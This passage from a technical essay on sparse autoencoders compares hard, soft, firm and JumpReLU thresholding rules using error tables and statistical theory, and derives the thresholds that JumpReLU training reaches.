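where l is 1 for keeping and 0 for dropping. The need for a readable list of features puts a similar constraint on an SAE.

Here are the errors for both examples. A Gaussian slab includes negative magnitudes, so all the rules treat negative scores as mirror images of positive ones. The third row uses the threshold, slope and offset that together minimize the squared error.

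| Rule | Threshold, weak | Error, weak | Threshold, strong | Error, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold, score unchanged | 2.82 | 0.262 | 3.02 | 0.195 |
| Slope from the slab (0.9 or 0.99) | 2.73 | 0.244 | 3.02 | 0.193 |
| Best line | 1.66 | 0.218 | 2.94 | 0.191 |
| Posterior mean | none | 0.206 | none | 0.173 |

The plain hard threshold has 27 percent more error than the minimum in the weak example and about 13 percent more in the strong one. Using the slab's slope removes about a third of the excess in the weak example but makes little difference in the strong one, where the slope is 0.99, close to 1.

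The best line in the weak example has no jump. It rises from zero at a score of 1.66, with a slope of 1.26. This works because the posterior mean rises steeply between scores of 2 and 4, and a steep line follows it better than a jump does. But this lower threshold passes 15 percent of scores, compared with 4 percent for the plain threshold, and 59 percent of the scores it passes come from absent features. If we fix the threshold at 2.73, so that the same scores pass as in the second row, the best line is 1.10z − 1.23 and the error is 0.235. About two thirds of the improvement from the second row to the third therefore comes from letting more features through, which makes the SAE's output harder to read.

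In the strong example, the best line keeps its jump and still has an error of 0.191. A straight line that follows the wide range of large magnitudes cannot also bend to follow the posterior mean near the threshold, but a more flexible curve could. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) replaces the jump with a ratio of polynomials that all features share. It proves that, under certain assumptions, such a function can reconstruct activations better than JumpReLU at the same sparsity budget, even when JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature and its outputs are rescaled by the best common factor. The theorem establishes that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

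### Overlapping directions

Deciding on each feature separately is optimal for reconstruction only if the features don't overlap. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from regression with two variables. When the variables are uncorrelated, the best model follows the keep-or-drop rule, keeping each variable whose posterior mean is at least half its estimate in the full model. With a correlation of 0.5, the decision on one variable depends on the other, and no pair of separate thresholds gives the best model.

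The damage was usually small in their numerical study of two variables with correlations from −0.9 to 0.9. Keeping every variable with a probability of at least one half gave the best model in 92 percent of cases when both variables mattered, and in about 85 percent when only one or neither did. Almost all the failures came from leaving out a variable that should have been included.

The rule does much worse when there are many near-copies of one variable. The evidence is split among the copies, so each can have a probability below one half even when at least one almost certainly belongs. The rule then drops them all, and the prediction is very poor if the variable is crucial. An SAE dictionary with several nearly parallel directions for one property could have the same problem. This differs from misjudging a single feature's magnitude, and no scalar activation function fixes it.

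### False activations and missed features

A threshold makes two kinds of mistake. It lets some absent features through, and it removes some features that are present.

In the weak example, a threshold of θ = 2.82 removes 63 percent of active features and keeps only 0.5 percent of absent ones. Absent features are nine times as common as active ones, however, so they still make up about a tenth of everything kept. The feature is active on 10 percent of inputs but passes the threshold on only 4.2 percent. This is the best hard threshold for squared error, so an SAE's L0 can be far lower than the true number of active features even when its thresholds are set correctly.

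Most of the missed features are small. About three quarters have a magnitude below 2, or two standard deviations of the noise, and 93 percent have a magnitude below 3. The chance of missing a feature depends strongly on its magnitude:

| True magnitude | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of falling below 2.82 | 97% | 79% | 43% | 12% | 1.5% |

The threshold misses most of the active features, but the missed ones carry only a fifth of the active features' total squared magnitude. In the strong example, it misses 24 percent of active features, and these carry only 1 percent of the squared magnitude. False activations are also rarer in that example, occurring for 0.25 percent of absent features and making up 3 percent of the features kept.

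We can divide the error of the plain hard threshold in the same way. The columns may not add up exactly to their totals because of rounding.

| Source of error | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features that pass | 0.043 | 0.025 |
| Active features that fall below the threshold | 0.177 | 0.093 |
| Noise in the active features that pass | 0.042 | 0.076 |
| Total | 0.262 | 0.195 |

Missed features cause two thirds of the error in the weak example, even though the threshold is not too high. Lowering it would recover some weak features but let in more absent ones, and at 2.82 the two effects on the error balance. A better function couldn't recover most of the loss either, because a weak feature and an absent one often produce the same score. Replacing every zero below the threshold with the posterior mean would lower the total error by only 0.030.

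### Where the excess risk lies

The plain threshold's excess risk in the weak example is 0.056. To see how much each range of scores contributes, we can multiply the squared distance from the posterior mean at each score by how often that score occurs, then add up the results within each range.

| Size of score | Share of scores | Share of excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 90.6% | 9% |
| 2 to 2.82 | 5.2% | 45% |
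| 2.82 to 3.5 | 1.4% | 30% |
| Above 3.5 | 2.7% | 16% |

About three quarters of the excess error comes from scores between 2 and 3.5, which are fewer than 7 percent of the total. Outputting zero for the great majority of scores adds very little error. For example, a score of 1 has a posterior mean of only 0.05, so rounding it to zero adds about 0.002 to the error on that input.

The loss above 3.5 has a different cause. The feature is probably active there, but the plain threshold doesn't shrink the score. The output is therefore too large by an amount that grows with the score, from half a unit at 5 to a whole unit at 10. With a slope of 0.9, this loss falls from 0.009 to less than 0.001, and almost all the remaining loss is near the threshold.

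### Why each feature needs its own threshold

The best threshold depends on how often a feature is active, how much noise its score contains and how its magnitudes are distributed. The next table starts from the weak example and changes one thing at a time. The last three rows use non-negative slabs with the same mean squared magnitude of 9.

| Setting | Best hard threshold |
|---|---|
| Weak example (p = 0.1, noise standard deviation 1, slab variance 9) | 2.82 |
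| Active on half of inputs | 1.75 |
| Active on 1 percent | 3.64 |
| Active on 0.1 percent | 4.29 |
| Noise standard deviation 0.5 | 1.44 |
| Noise standard deviation 2 | 6.58 |
| Slab variance 2 | 3.40 |
| Slab variance 4 | 2.96 |
| Slab variance 99 (the strong example) | 3.02 |
| Exponential slab | 2.68 |
| Uniform slab | 2.42 |
| Fixed magnitude of 3 | 2.00 |

Rarer features need higher thresholds because the same score is less likely to mean that a rare feature is present. The threshold rises slowly, since its square grows with the logarithm of the odds against the feature. If a feature's frequency falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, its threshold rises by only about half.

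The threshold is lowest when the slab variance is about 12 and rises if the variance is smaller or larger. When active magnitudes are small, a score far above the noise level is partly due to noise even if the feature is present. With a slab variance of 2, the posterior mean of a feature that is certainly active is only two thirds of its score, so keeping the score is better than zeroing it only when the feature's probability of being active is above 0.75. When active magnitudes are typically very large, a moderate score is more likely to come from noise.

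In the table, the threshold grows nearly in proportion to the noise standard deviation when the standard deviation goes from 0.5 to 1, but it more than doubles when the standard deviation goes from 1 to 2. Jansen finds a similar pattern for fixed lists of values. When some of the values are zero, the best soft threshold is proportional to the standard deviation for small noise and to its square for large noise, and the best hard threshold grows even faster. *Statistical Estimation* (2014) gives the usual reason for expecting the threshold to be proportional to the standard deviation, which is that it should cut off the coefficients that noise produces.

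The universal threshold, a well-known choice, depends only on the noise standard deviation σ and the number of coefficients n. It equals σ√(2 ln n), which is high enough to remove nearly all pure noise. For a dictionary of 131,072 entries, the width that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used in their main comparison, it would be 4.85σ. In the weak example, this threshold would give an error of 0.498, almost twice that of the best hard threshold. Jansen reports that practitioners often find the universal threshold too conservative for images, where it removes real detail and causes blur.

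Johnstone and Silverman show that the best threshold depends heavily on how many values are non-zero, even when the slab and noise stay the same. In each test they took 10,000 values, drew between 5 and all 10,000 of them uniformly from −5 to 5, set the rest to zero, and added noise of variance 1. The best threshold was the universal one, about 4.3, when 5 values were non-zero, but when all of them were, it was best not to threshold. They describe the results as "disastrous" when a threshold meant for dense signals is used on sparse ones, or the reverse.

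The same mismatch can occur within one SAE. For example, two features could have the same noise and slab as the weak example, with one active on 10 percent of inputs and the other on 0.1 percent.

| Threshold | Error, common feature | Error, rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2.82 (best for the common feature) | 0.262 | 0.049 |
| 3.09 (best single threshold for both) | 0.271 | 0.025 |
| 4.29 (best for the rare feature) | 0.415 | 0.005 |
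| Always output zero | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The compromise raises the average error of the two features by about 11 percent compared with separate thresholds, but the rare feature does much worse. Its error is nearly three times what it would be if the SAE never reported it, because almost all of its activations are false. This would hardly show in the total squared error, since the common feature contributes most of it.

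JumpReLU's separate thresholds avoid this compromise, whereas a trained BatchTopK SAE has only one threshold. The separate thresholds also let the number of active features vary from token to token, as He and colleagues point out (a token is a word or part of a word). *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats both designs as the state of the art.

A shared threshold is less restrictive than the table suggests, because the encoder can adjust each feature's scores. If the shared threshold is 3.09 but a rare feature should pass only above 4.29, training could lower that feature's encoder bias by 1.20. This would give the right threshold but also shrink every magnitude that passes by 1.20. Scaling the feature's encoder weights and bias down and its decoder direction up by the same factor would avoid the shrinkage, but only if training lets the lengths of the decoder directions vary. If they must all have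 length 1, a shared threshold does constrain each feature's estimate.

### Instability at the jump

In the weak example, a score of 2.81 gives an output of 0, and a score of 2.83 gives 2.83. The posterior mean rises by only about 0.04 between those scores. A reader who sees the feature switch on may think something important has changed in the input, even though the evidence for the feature is almost the same.

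Enough scores lie just above the threshold that lowering every score by 0.1, a tenth of the noise standard deviation, would switch off about 7 percent of the features that had passed. The SAE is least reliable for features whose true magnitude is close to the threshold. If the magnitude is exactly at the threshold of 2.82, the SAE reports zero half the time and an average of 3.6 the other half. Its mean squared error is then about 4.5, compared with 1 if the score always passed unchanged.

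The effect on reconstruction may be much smaller. At the best threshold, keeping a feature and dropping it have the same expected squared error, so a small change in the score that flips the decision has almost no effect on the average error. This argument applies to the scalar model, but an experiment with trained SAEs is consistent with it. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the pre-activations of JumpReLU SAEs before the threshold, with a penalty that pulled L0 towards 256. In runs where L0 stayed between 240 and 320, reconstruction quality did not track how stable the selection of features was.

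The noise did change how many features passed. In the two noisiest settings L0 fell to 122 and 203, because the noise pushed scores below the thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. In another setting L0 was 30 percent above its target. Across all the JumpReLU runs, higher L0 went with better reconstruction (correlation 0.75). An SAE can therefore be unreliable about which borderline features pass on a given input and still reconstruct well, provided that roughly the right number pass.

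## What is gained by not shrinking above the threshold?

Unlike JumpReLU and TopK, a ReLU with a lowered bias subtracts the threshold from every score that passes. Leaving out the subtraction helps strong features, but whether it lowers the average error depends on how strong the active features are and how many scores the rule may keep. Figures without a named source are new calculations.

### One number with two jobs

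Soft thresholding comes from the L1 penalty. For a single score z, it picks the output a that minimizes

½(z − a)² + θ|a|.

Soft thresholding minimizes ½(z − a)² plus a penalty that adds θ for each unit of output, however large the output already is. If z is positive, the minimum is at a = z − θ, or at zero if z is below θ. Hard thresholding minimizes ½(z − a)² plus a fixed penalty of ½θ² for any non-zero output. Because this penalty doesn't grow with the output, hard thresholding leaves scores above θ unchanged.

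Soft thresholding subtracts θ, the same threshold that keeps noise out, from every feature that passes. The output for a feature far above the threshold averages a − θ, so its mean squared error is σ² + θ², compared with σ² under a hard threshold.

The next table gives the mean squared error at several fixed magnitudes, with noise variance 1. The thresholds are the best ones for the weak-signal example.

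| True magnitude | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, θ = 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 2.11 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| Hard, θ = 2.82 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 3.62 | 4.36 | 2.55 | 1.27 | 1.00 |

The soft rule is more accurate for features with magnitudes from 1 to about 3.8, because its lower threshold misses fewer of them. Above that range the hard rule is more accurate, and for very strong features its error is about a third of the soft rule's.

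### Shrinkage from a penalty and shrinkage that corrects for noise

The posterior mean is also lower than the score, because it subtracts the average noise among inputs with that score. This amount varies with the score, whereas soft thresholding subtracts the same amount from every score above the threshold.

| Amount subtracted from a score of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
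| Posterior mean, weak signal | 0.95 | 1.68 | 1.20 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best soft threshold, weak signal | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Posterior mean, strong signal | 0.98 | 1.85 | 1.55 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Best soft threshold, strong signal | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

In both examples, the posterior mean subtracts a lot from scores of 2 and 3, where the feature may well be absent, and much less from a score of 4. At a score of 10 in the strong example, the soft rule subtracts twelve times as much as the posterior mean, and almost all of what it subtracts is a side effect of the penalty.

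For the exponential slab with mean 2.12, the posterior mean subtracts a constant 0.47 from large scores, but a soft threshold of 0.47 would let through 32 percent of absent features. Soft thresholding uses one parameter for both the threshold and the amount subtracted, so it can't set both correctly.

We can keep the hard rule's threshold but subtract a separate constant from every score that passes. The best constant is the average noise among those scores, which is positive because noise pushed some of them over the threshold. It is 0.73 in the weak example and 0.19 in the strong one, whereas soft thresholding at the same thresholds would subtract 2.82 and 3.02. Subtracting 0.73 in the weak example lowers the error from 0.262 to 0.240. JumpReLU can subtract such a constant through its encoder bias.

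### Each rule at its best threshold

Removing the shrinkage increases the error in the weak example but greatly reduces it in the strong one. In the weak example, the best soft threshold is near 1.4 and has an error of 0.235, compared with 0.262 for the best plain hard threshold. In the strong example, the best soft threshold is near 1.2 and has an error of 0.302, compared with 0.195 for the hard rule.

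The soft rule does badly in the strong example because no threshold works well for it. At θ = 1.2, absent features that pass contribute 0.086 to the error and active features contribute 0.216. Raising the threshold would remove more noise, but most active features are far above it, and shrinkage would add the larger θ² to the error of each one. In the weak example, about 80 percent of active features have magnitudes below 3.8, so fewer of them incur the full θ² error.

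When features are active on 10 percent of inputs and the noise variance is 1, hard and soft thresholding have equal error at a slab variance of about 15. The typical active magnitude is then just under four standard deviations of the noise. Rarer features favor hard thresholding because they need a higher threshold, which increases the error from soft thresholding's shrinkage. If the weak example's feature is active on only 1 percent of inputs, hard thresholding is slightly better, with an error of 0.036 against 0.037.

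The weak example's result doesn't depend on its unrealistic negative magnitudes. If a feature is active on 10 percent of inputs, as before, but always has magnitude 3 when active, one-sided soft thresholding has an error of 0.26 and one-sided hard thresholding has an error of 0.32.

Larger encoder weights can also offset some of a ReLU's shrinkage. The best line in the weak example, which has an error of 0.218, is soft thresholding at 1.66 followed by multiplication by 1.26. So the ReLU's shape is reasonable for weak features, although an L1 penalty discourages the extra scale because the penalty grows with the outputs.

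### Comparing at the same sparsity

The soft rule does better in the weak example, but it keeps many more false features. At θ = 1.4 it keeps about 21 percent of scores, and more than two thirds of those come from absent features. The best hard rule keeps about 4 percent, so anyone reading the SAE's output would have about five times as many active features to look at with the soft rule.

Researchers usually compare SAE designs at the same L0, which prevents the soft rule from using a lower threshold. For one feature, keeping the same share of scores means using the same threshold, so we can compare the two rules directly. The numbers below are for the weak example.

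| Share of scores kept | Threshold | Error, soft | Error, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1.40 | 0.235 | 0.640 |
| 9.4% | 2.00 | 0.286 | 0.383 |
| 7.1% | 2.23 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| 4.2% | 2.82 | 0.421 | 0.262 |
| 2.7% | 3.50 | 0.536 | 0.308 |

The soft rule has 60 percent more error than the hard rule at the hard rule's best threshold, but the hard rule has nearly three times the soft rule's error at the soft rule's best threshold. Comparing the rules at a fixed L0 therefore favours hard rules when L0 is low, but not at every L0.

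A short calculation shows where the switch happens. Take any positive score that passes. Its error is z − a under the hard rule and z − a − θ under the soft rule. The difference between the squared errors is

(z − a − θ)² − (z − a)² = θ² − 2θ(z − a).

The noise in a score is z − a. The soft rule is better than the hard rule when the average noise in the scores that pass exceeds θ/2, and worse when it is below θ/2. (For negative scores, the same holds with the signs reversed.) This doesn't require Gaussian noise or a particular slab.

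At a low threshold, many of the scores that pass are pure noise, and subtracting θ removes much of the resulting error. In the weak example, the average noise among passing scores is 1.38 at θ = 1.4, about twice the 0.7 needed for the soft rule to do better. At θ = 2.82, the average is 0.73, about half of the 1.41 needed.

In the weak example, soft thresholding becomes more accurate than hard thresholding once about 7 percent of scores are kept, which is below the feature's true frequency of 10 percent. An SAE that kept as many scores as there were active features would therefore be more accurate with soft thresholding. In the strong example, the change comes at about 14 percent. When both methods keep 7.9 percent of scores, the best share for hard thresholding, soft thresholding has an error of 0.82, more than four times that of hard thresholding.

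Rescaling the soft rule's output closes some of this gap. In the weak example, multiplying by the best constant, 1.75, lowers the soft rule's error at the hard rule's threshold from 0.42 to 0.31. In the strong example, the best constant is 1.25 and lowers the error from 0.82 to 0.43. The rescaled rule still doesn't match the hard rule in either example, because soft thresholding subtracts the same amount from features of every size and a constant factor can exactly correct for that at only one size.

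Comparing at fixed L0 is reasonable if the aim is a short list of active features. But it doesn't show that unshrunk scores are better estimates in general, because a soft rule allowed to keep more scores might have lower error.

### Worst-case theory

Statisticians often compare estimators without assuming a slab. They limit the number of non-zero values, let the magnitudes be as awkward as possible for each estimator, and look for the estimator whose worst case is least bad. They call its error the minimax risk. Guo, Weng and Maleki (2023), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Aware Minimaxity and Higher-Order Asymptotics*, start from the classical result for n independent scores, of which at most k have non-zero magnitudes. As k/n goes to zero, the minimax risk for the whole list approaches

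2σ²k ln(n/k).

Soft and hard thresholding both reach this value with the threshold σ√(2 ln(n/k)). By this standard, there is nothing to choose between them.

Each rule has some magnitude at which it loses about θ² per active feature, and for the threshold above θ² is exactly 2σ² ln(n/k). For soft thresholding, the worst magnitudes are infinitely large, as *Statistical Estimation* shows, because every such feature pays the full θ² for shrinkage. For hard thresholding, the worst magnitudes are near the threshold. A feature slightly below it usually becomes zero, and the squared error is then nearly θ². The theorem compares these two worst cases and finds that they agree in the limit. (Whether the logarithm survives when the noise is interference is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

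The tie holds only in the limit of extreme sparsity. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2011), in *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, computed the worst-case error per value at ordinary levels of sparsity, with noise variance 1 and each rule's threshold chosen to make its worst case as small as possible:

| Share of values that are non-zero | Hard | Soft | Best possible |
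|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0729 | 0.0612 | 0.0533 |
| 10% | 0.4497 | 0.3288 | 0.3025 |
| 25% | 0.8141 | 0.5829 | 0.5516 |

At 10 percent, soft thresholding's worst-case error is within 9 percent of the lowest possible, while hard thresholding's is 49 percent above it. The function in the last column is the posterior mean under the prior that makes the problem hardest. Donoho and colleagues note that soft thresholding is often criticized for shrinking large values too much, but hard thresholding has a larger worst-case error.

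These numbers are consistent with the strong example, in which hard thresholding does much better. In a worst case, every active feature has the magnitude that causes the most error. In the strong example, only a small share of the active features are near the hard threshold, and most have magnitudes at which the hard rule is nearly perfect.

### What changes with signal strength

Guo and colleagues argue that the classical result hides the effect of signal strength, because the worst case always picks the strength that suits it. They add a limit on strength. The squared magnitudes of the k non-zero values may total at most kτ², so τ is a cap on their typical size. Let μ = τ/σ be the signal-to-noise ratio and p = k/n the share of non-zero values. They then let p go to zero and find different preferred estimators depending on how μ behaves:

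| Signal-to-noise ratio | Condition as p → 0 | Preferred estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | μ → 0 | Multiply every score by a small constant |
| Moderate | μ → ∞, but more slowly than √ln(1/p) | Soft thresholding, then multiplication by a constant |
| High | μ grows faster than √ln(1/p) | Hard thresholding |

The boundary is at √ln(1/p) because about one in every 1/p scores contains a non-zero signal, and the largest noise among that many scores is of order √ln(1/p). Noise therefore hides signals well below this level but not those well above it.

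At low signal-to-noise ratios, the best constant is pμ²/(1 + pμ²), which is about 0.0025 for p = 0.01 and μ = 0.5. Using it reduces the error by only about a quarter of a percent compared with always answering zero, and it gives every score a non-zero output. In an SAE, it would be more practical to leave such a feature off. Hard thresholding can do that with a very high threshold, and Guo and colleagues prove that in the worst case it can do no better than always answering zero.

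For moderate ratios, the estimator sets its threshold at twice the typical magnitude, 2τ, and shrinks what passes. With μ = 2 and p = 0.0001, for example, the threshold is four noise standard deviations and the remainder is multiplied by 0.32. Guo and colleagues call this estimator nearly optimal rather than optimal because their upper and lower bounds do not quite meet. Hard thresholding again does no better in the worst case than always estimating zero. Soft thresholding alone improves on zero, but by much less than soft thresholding combined with the further shrinkage.

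For high ratios, hard thresholding at σ√(2 ln(1/p)) is optimal to a finer approximation than the classical theorem uses, and soft thresholding isn't. Writing ν = √(2 ln(1/p)), the worst-case errors per active feature, in units of σ², are

hard: 2 ln(1/p) − 2ν√(2 ln ν)

soft: 2 ln(1/p) − 6 ln ν

plus smaller terms. The leading term is the same, so the classical theorem cannot distinguish them. These formulas are a guide to the ordering and shouldn't be used to predict errors. At p = 0.001 the leading term is 13.8 and the correction for hard thresholding is already 12.0, so the neglected terms could easily matter.

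Guo and colleagues found the same order in simulations at finite sizes. They generated lists of 500 and 5,000 values in which all non-zero values had the same magnitude, and tuned every estimator for the lowest error. Hard thresholding was best when the noise was small, soft thresholding combined with scaling was best at intermediate noise, and multiplying every score by a constant was best when the noise was large.

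The scores in these results have independent noise, but an SAE's features overlap. *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to regression with random Gaussian variables, which are not exactly perpendicular. There, the counterpart of hard thresholding is best subset selection, which chooses the k variables that fit the data best and doesn't shrink their coefficients. In the low and moderate regimes, the ratio of its worst-case error to the minimum grows without bound. It does worse than a hard threshold because it selects k variables even when the evidence for every variable is weak, while a hard threshold can reject them all.

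In small simulations with 75 observations and 75 or 150 variables, best subset selection was the most accurate method at very high signal-to-noise ratios, but it deteriorated quickly as the noise grew. The theory requires far fewer active variables than observations, which for an SAE corresponds to far fewer active features than activation dimensions. It supports the same ordering when features overlap mildly, but an SAE with strongly overlapping or correlated features may not satisfy its assumptions.

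### Firm thresholding

A rule doesn't have to choose between shrinking everything that passes and shrinking nothing. Gao and Bruce (1997), in *WaveShrink with Firm Shrinkage*, introduced firm thresholding, which has a lower threshold θ₁ and an upper threshold θ₂. For a positive score, the output is

0 if z ≤ θ₁

θ₂(z − θ₁)/(θ₂ − θ₁) if θ₁ < z < θ₂

z if z ≥ θ₂.

In firm thresholding, the output rises in a straight line from zero at θ₁ to the full score at θ₂. Moving θ₂ to infinity gives soft thresholding, and moving it down to θ₁ gives hard thresholding. Firm thresholding also minimizes a penalized squared error. The slope of its penalty is θ₁ at zero output and falls linearly to zero at θ₂, so the penalty stops growing once the output reaches θ₂.

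The next table compares the shape of firm thresholding with that of the posterior mean. The firm thresholds, 1.8 and 6 in the weak example and 2.2 and 4 in the strong one, are close to the best choices.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, weak | 0.05 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 3.53 | 4.50 | 5.40 | 9.00 |
| Firm, weak | 0 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 3.14 | 4.57 | 6.00 | 10.00 |
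| Posterior mean, strong | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 3.83 | 4.95 | 5.94 | 9.90 |
| Firm, strong | 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 |

The firm rule follows the steep part of the posterior mean, where the hard rule jumps. Its error is 0.216 in the weak example and 0.177 in the strong one, where the minimum errors are 0.206 and 0.173. In both examples it has lower error than soft or hard thresholding, and it removes about four fifths of the hard rule's error above the minimum. Its main fault in the weak example is that it doesn't shrink values above 6, which the posterior mean under a Gaussian slab shrinks by 10 percent.

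Firm thresholding also has a slightly lower worst-case error than soft thresholding. When 10 percent of values are non-zero, Donoho and colleagues give its error as 0.3165, compared with 0.3288 for soft thresholding and a best possible 0.3025. Bruce and Gao (1995), in *WaveShrink*, report that an earlier version, which they called semisoft, has a lower risk than hard thresholding throughout and is less sensitive to small changes in the data. It is less sensitive because it is continuous, so a small change in a score near θ₁ or θ₂ changes the output only slightly.

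Continuity also matters when the threshold is computed from noisy data. *Adaptive Threshold Estimation by FDR* (Jiang and Zhang, 2013) studied a threshold set by a false-discovery-rate rule, which aims to limit the share of surviving scores that are pure noise. The threshold falls as more scores survive. With 10,000 scores and a target of 10 percent, it is 4.42 noise standard deviations if one score survives, 3.29 if 100 do and 2.58 if 1,000 do.

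Jiang and Zhang prove that a family of smooth rules between soft and firm thresholding, used with this threshold, approaches the minimax risk without knowing the sparsity in advance. This holds whether the list has a single non-zero value or any number up to a vanishing fraction of its length. Their proof needs a slope below 2, which excludes hard thresholding and the firm rule for the strong example, whose slope is 2.2. Combining this with earlier results on hard thresholding, they conclude that smooth rules have a proven advantage when the signal is fairly weak and very sparse. Their result concerns thresholds estimated from one list of scores. An SAE learns each threshold from many inputs, so its thresholds should vary less by chance, and this advantage may be smaller.

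Much of the firm rule's gain in the two examples comes from keeping more scores. In the weak example, the firm rule keeps 12 percent of scores, three times as many as the best hard rule. If the lower threshold is fixed at 2.82 so that both rules keep the same scores, a firm rule that returns to the full score at 3.5 has an error of about 0.254, compared with 0.262 for the hard rule. At that sparsity, smoothing the jump removes only about 15 percent of the hard rule's excess risk.

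## Which threshold does JumpReLU training reach?

The best hard threshold for a feature depends on its frequency, its noise and its slab, and nobody knows these for a real language model. JumpReLU training searches for each threshold by gradient descent on the reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for every active feature:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The threshold that JumpReLU training reaches depends on λ and on whether the SAE's reconstruction target includes the noise in a feature's score. It is the best hard threshold only in special cases.

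### Why one input gives no gradient

Suppose λ is 1 and, on some input, a feature has magnitude 2.5 and score 3. If θ is below 3, the feature passes and adds (3 − 2.5)² + 1 = 1.25 to the loss. If θ is above 3, the feature becomes zero and adds 2.5² = 6.25. Moving θ from 1 to 2, or from 4 to 5, doesn't change the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is therefore zero everywhere except at 3, where it doesn't exist, so ordinary gradient descent would not move θ.

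The average loss over many inputs, however, is a smooth function of θ if the scores have a continuous distribution, because each input has its jump at a different place. When θ rises by a small amount δ, the inputs with scores between θ and θ + δ lose the feature. Their share is f(θ)δ, where f is the density of the scores. The average loss changes by this share times the average height of their jumps.

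To find that height, let d be the feature's decoder direction, with length 1, and let r be what remains of x after subtracting the decoder's constant and the contributions of all other features. For a score at the threshold, the squared error is ‖r − θd‖² with the feature and ‖r‖² without it. Dropping the feature therefore adds 2θ(d · r) − θ² to the squared error and saves λ. This gives

derivative of the average loss = (E[2θ(d · r) − θ² | z = θ] − λ) × f(θ).

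Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the same expression from the rule for differentiating an integral whose boundary moves. If the bracket is positive, raising the threshold would raise the loss, so gradient descent lowers the threshold. The density f(θ) affects only the size of the gradient. When few scores lie near the threshold, moving it has little effect on the average loss.

### The two substitute derivatives

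The formula contains an average over inputs whose score is exactly θ, and no finite batch has any. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this with straight-through estimators. The forward pass uses the real JumpReLU, and the backward pass replaces two derivatives that are zero almost everywhere:

derivative of the output with respect to θ: −(θ/ε) × K((z − θ)/ε)

derivative of the active count with respect to θ: −(1/ε) × K((z − θ)/ε)

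K is a kernel, a bump with area 1 centred on zero. JumpReLU training uses a rectangle, which equals 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere, so only scores within ε/2 of the threshold contribute, where ε is the bandwidth. As θ rises past a score, the real output drops abruptly by θ and the real count by 1. The substitutes spread these drops over a distance ε.

The proof that this estimates the right gradient is short.

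1. The squared error changes with the feature's output at a rate of −2d · (x − x̂). Multiplying by the first substitute gives 2θ d · (x − x̂) × K/ε.
2. The penalty contributes −λ × K/ε.
3. Averaging over a batch of N inputs gives (1/(Nε)) × Σ (2θ d · (x − x̂) − λ) × K((z − θ)/ε).

The last expression is a weighted kernel density estimate. Without weights, a rectangular kernel estimates the density at θ by counting the samples in a window around θ and dividing by Nε. Here each sample has a weight, so the expression estimates the average weight at θ times the density at θ.

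The reconstruction x̂ includes the feature's own output if the score is just above θ, but not if it is just below. So the weight before subtracting λ is about 2θ(d · r) − 2θ² above the threshold and 2θ(d · r) below it. A symmetric window averages the two, which gives the exact formula's 2θ(d · r) − θ². Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (parabolic) kernels and found little difference.

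### When other features' reconstructions remove the noise

Setting the exact gradient to zero gives the value at which a threshold stops moving. This step and the numbers based on it are new and unpublished. They assume that decoder directions have length 1 and that the encoder does not rescale the score.

The condition is

2θ × E[d · r | z = θ] − θ² = λ,

and the answer depends on what r contains.

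Suppose first that all the noise in a score is interference from other features, and that the SAE reconstructs those features accurately. Subtracting their contributions then removes the interference, and what remains along d is the feature's true magnitude a. Its average at a given score is the posterior mean, so

2θη*(θ) − θ² = λ.

With no penalty (λ = 0), this becomes η*(θ) = θ/2, the keep-or-drop rule, so the exact gradient would lead to the best hard threshold. Any positive λ raises the threshold above it. A small penalty shortens the list of active features with a fairly small increase in error. In the weak-signal example, λ = 4 raises the threshold from 2.82 to 3.19, which reduces the share of scores kept from 4.2 to 3.3 percent and increases the error from 0.262 to 0.278.

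### When the noise is part of the input

Now suppose that the dictionary directions are perpendicular and that the noise is a real part of the activation vector. It could come from features that the dictionary lacks, for example. Subtracting the other features leaves this noise in place, so d · r equals the score z itself. At the threshold the condition becomes

2θ² − θ² = λ, or θ = √λ.

This formula includes neither the noise level nor the feature's frequency, because the SAE is trained to reproduce x, including its noise. Keeping a score z lowers the squared error by z², so keeping the feature lowers the loss whenever z² exceeds λ.

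Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the same result differently. They treat an SAE's encoder as one step of an iterative sparse coding algorithm and show that an L0 penalty then produces JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ). Their loss multiplies the squared error by ½. Without that factor, the threshold would be √λ.

The next table gives both results for the weak example. The percentages count scores of both signs.

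| λ | θ, noise removed | Scores kept | θ, noise in the input | Scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.82 | 4.2% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.92 | 3.9% | 1 | 36% |
| 4 | 3.19 | 3.3% | 2 | 9.4% |
| 9 | 3.64 | 2.5% | 3 | 3.7% |
| 16 | 4.49 | 1.6% | 4 | 2.1% |
| 25 | 5.59 | 0.8% | 5 | 1.1% |

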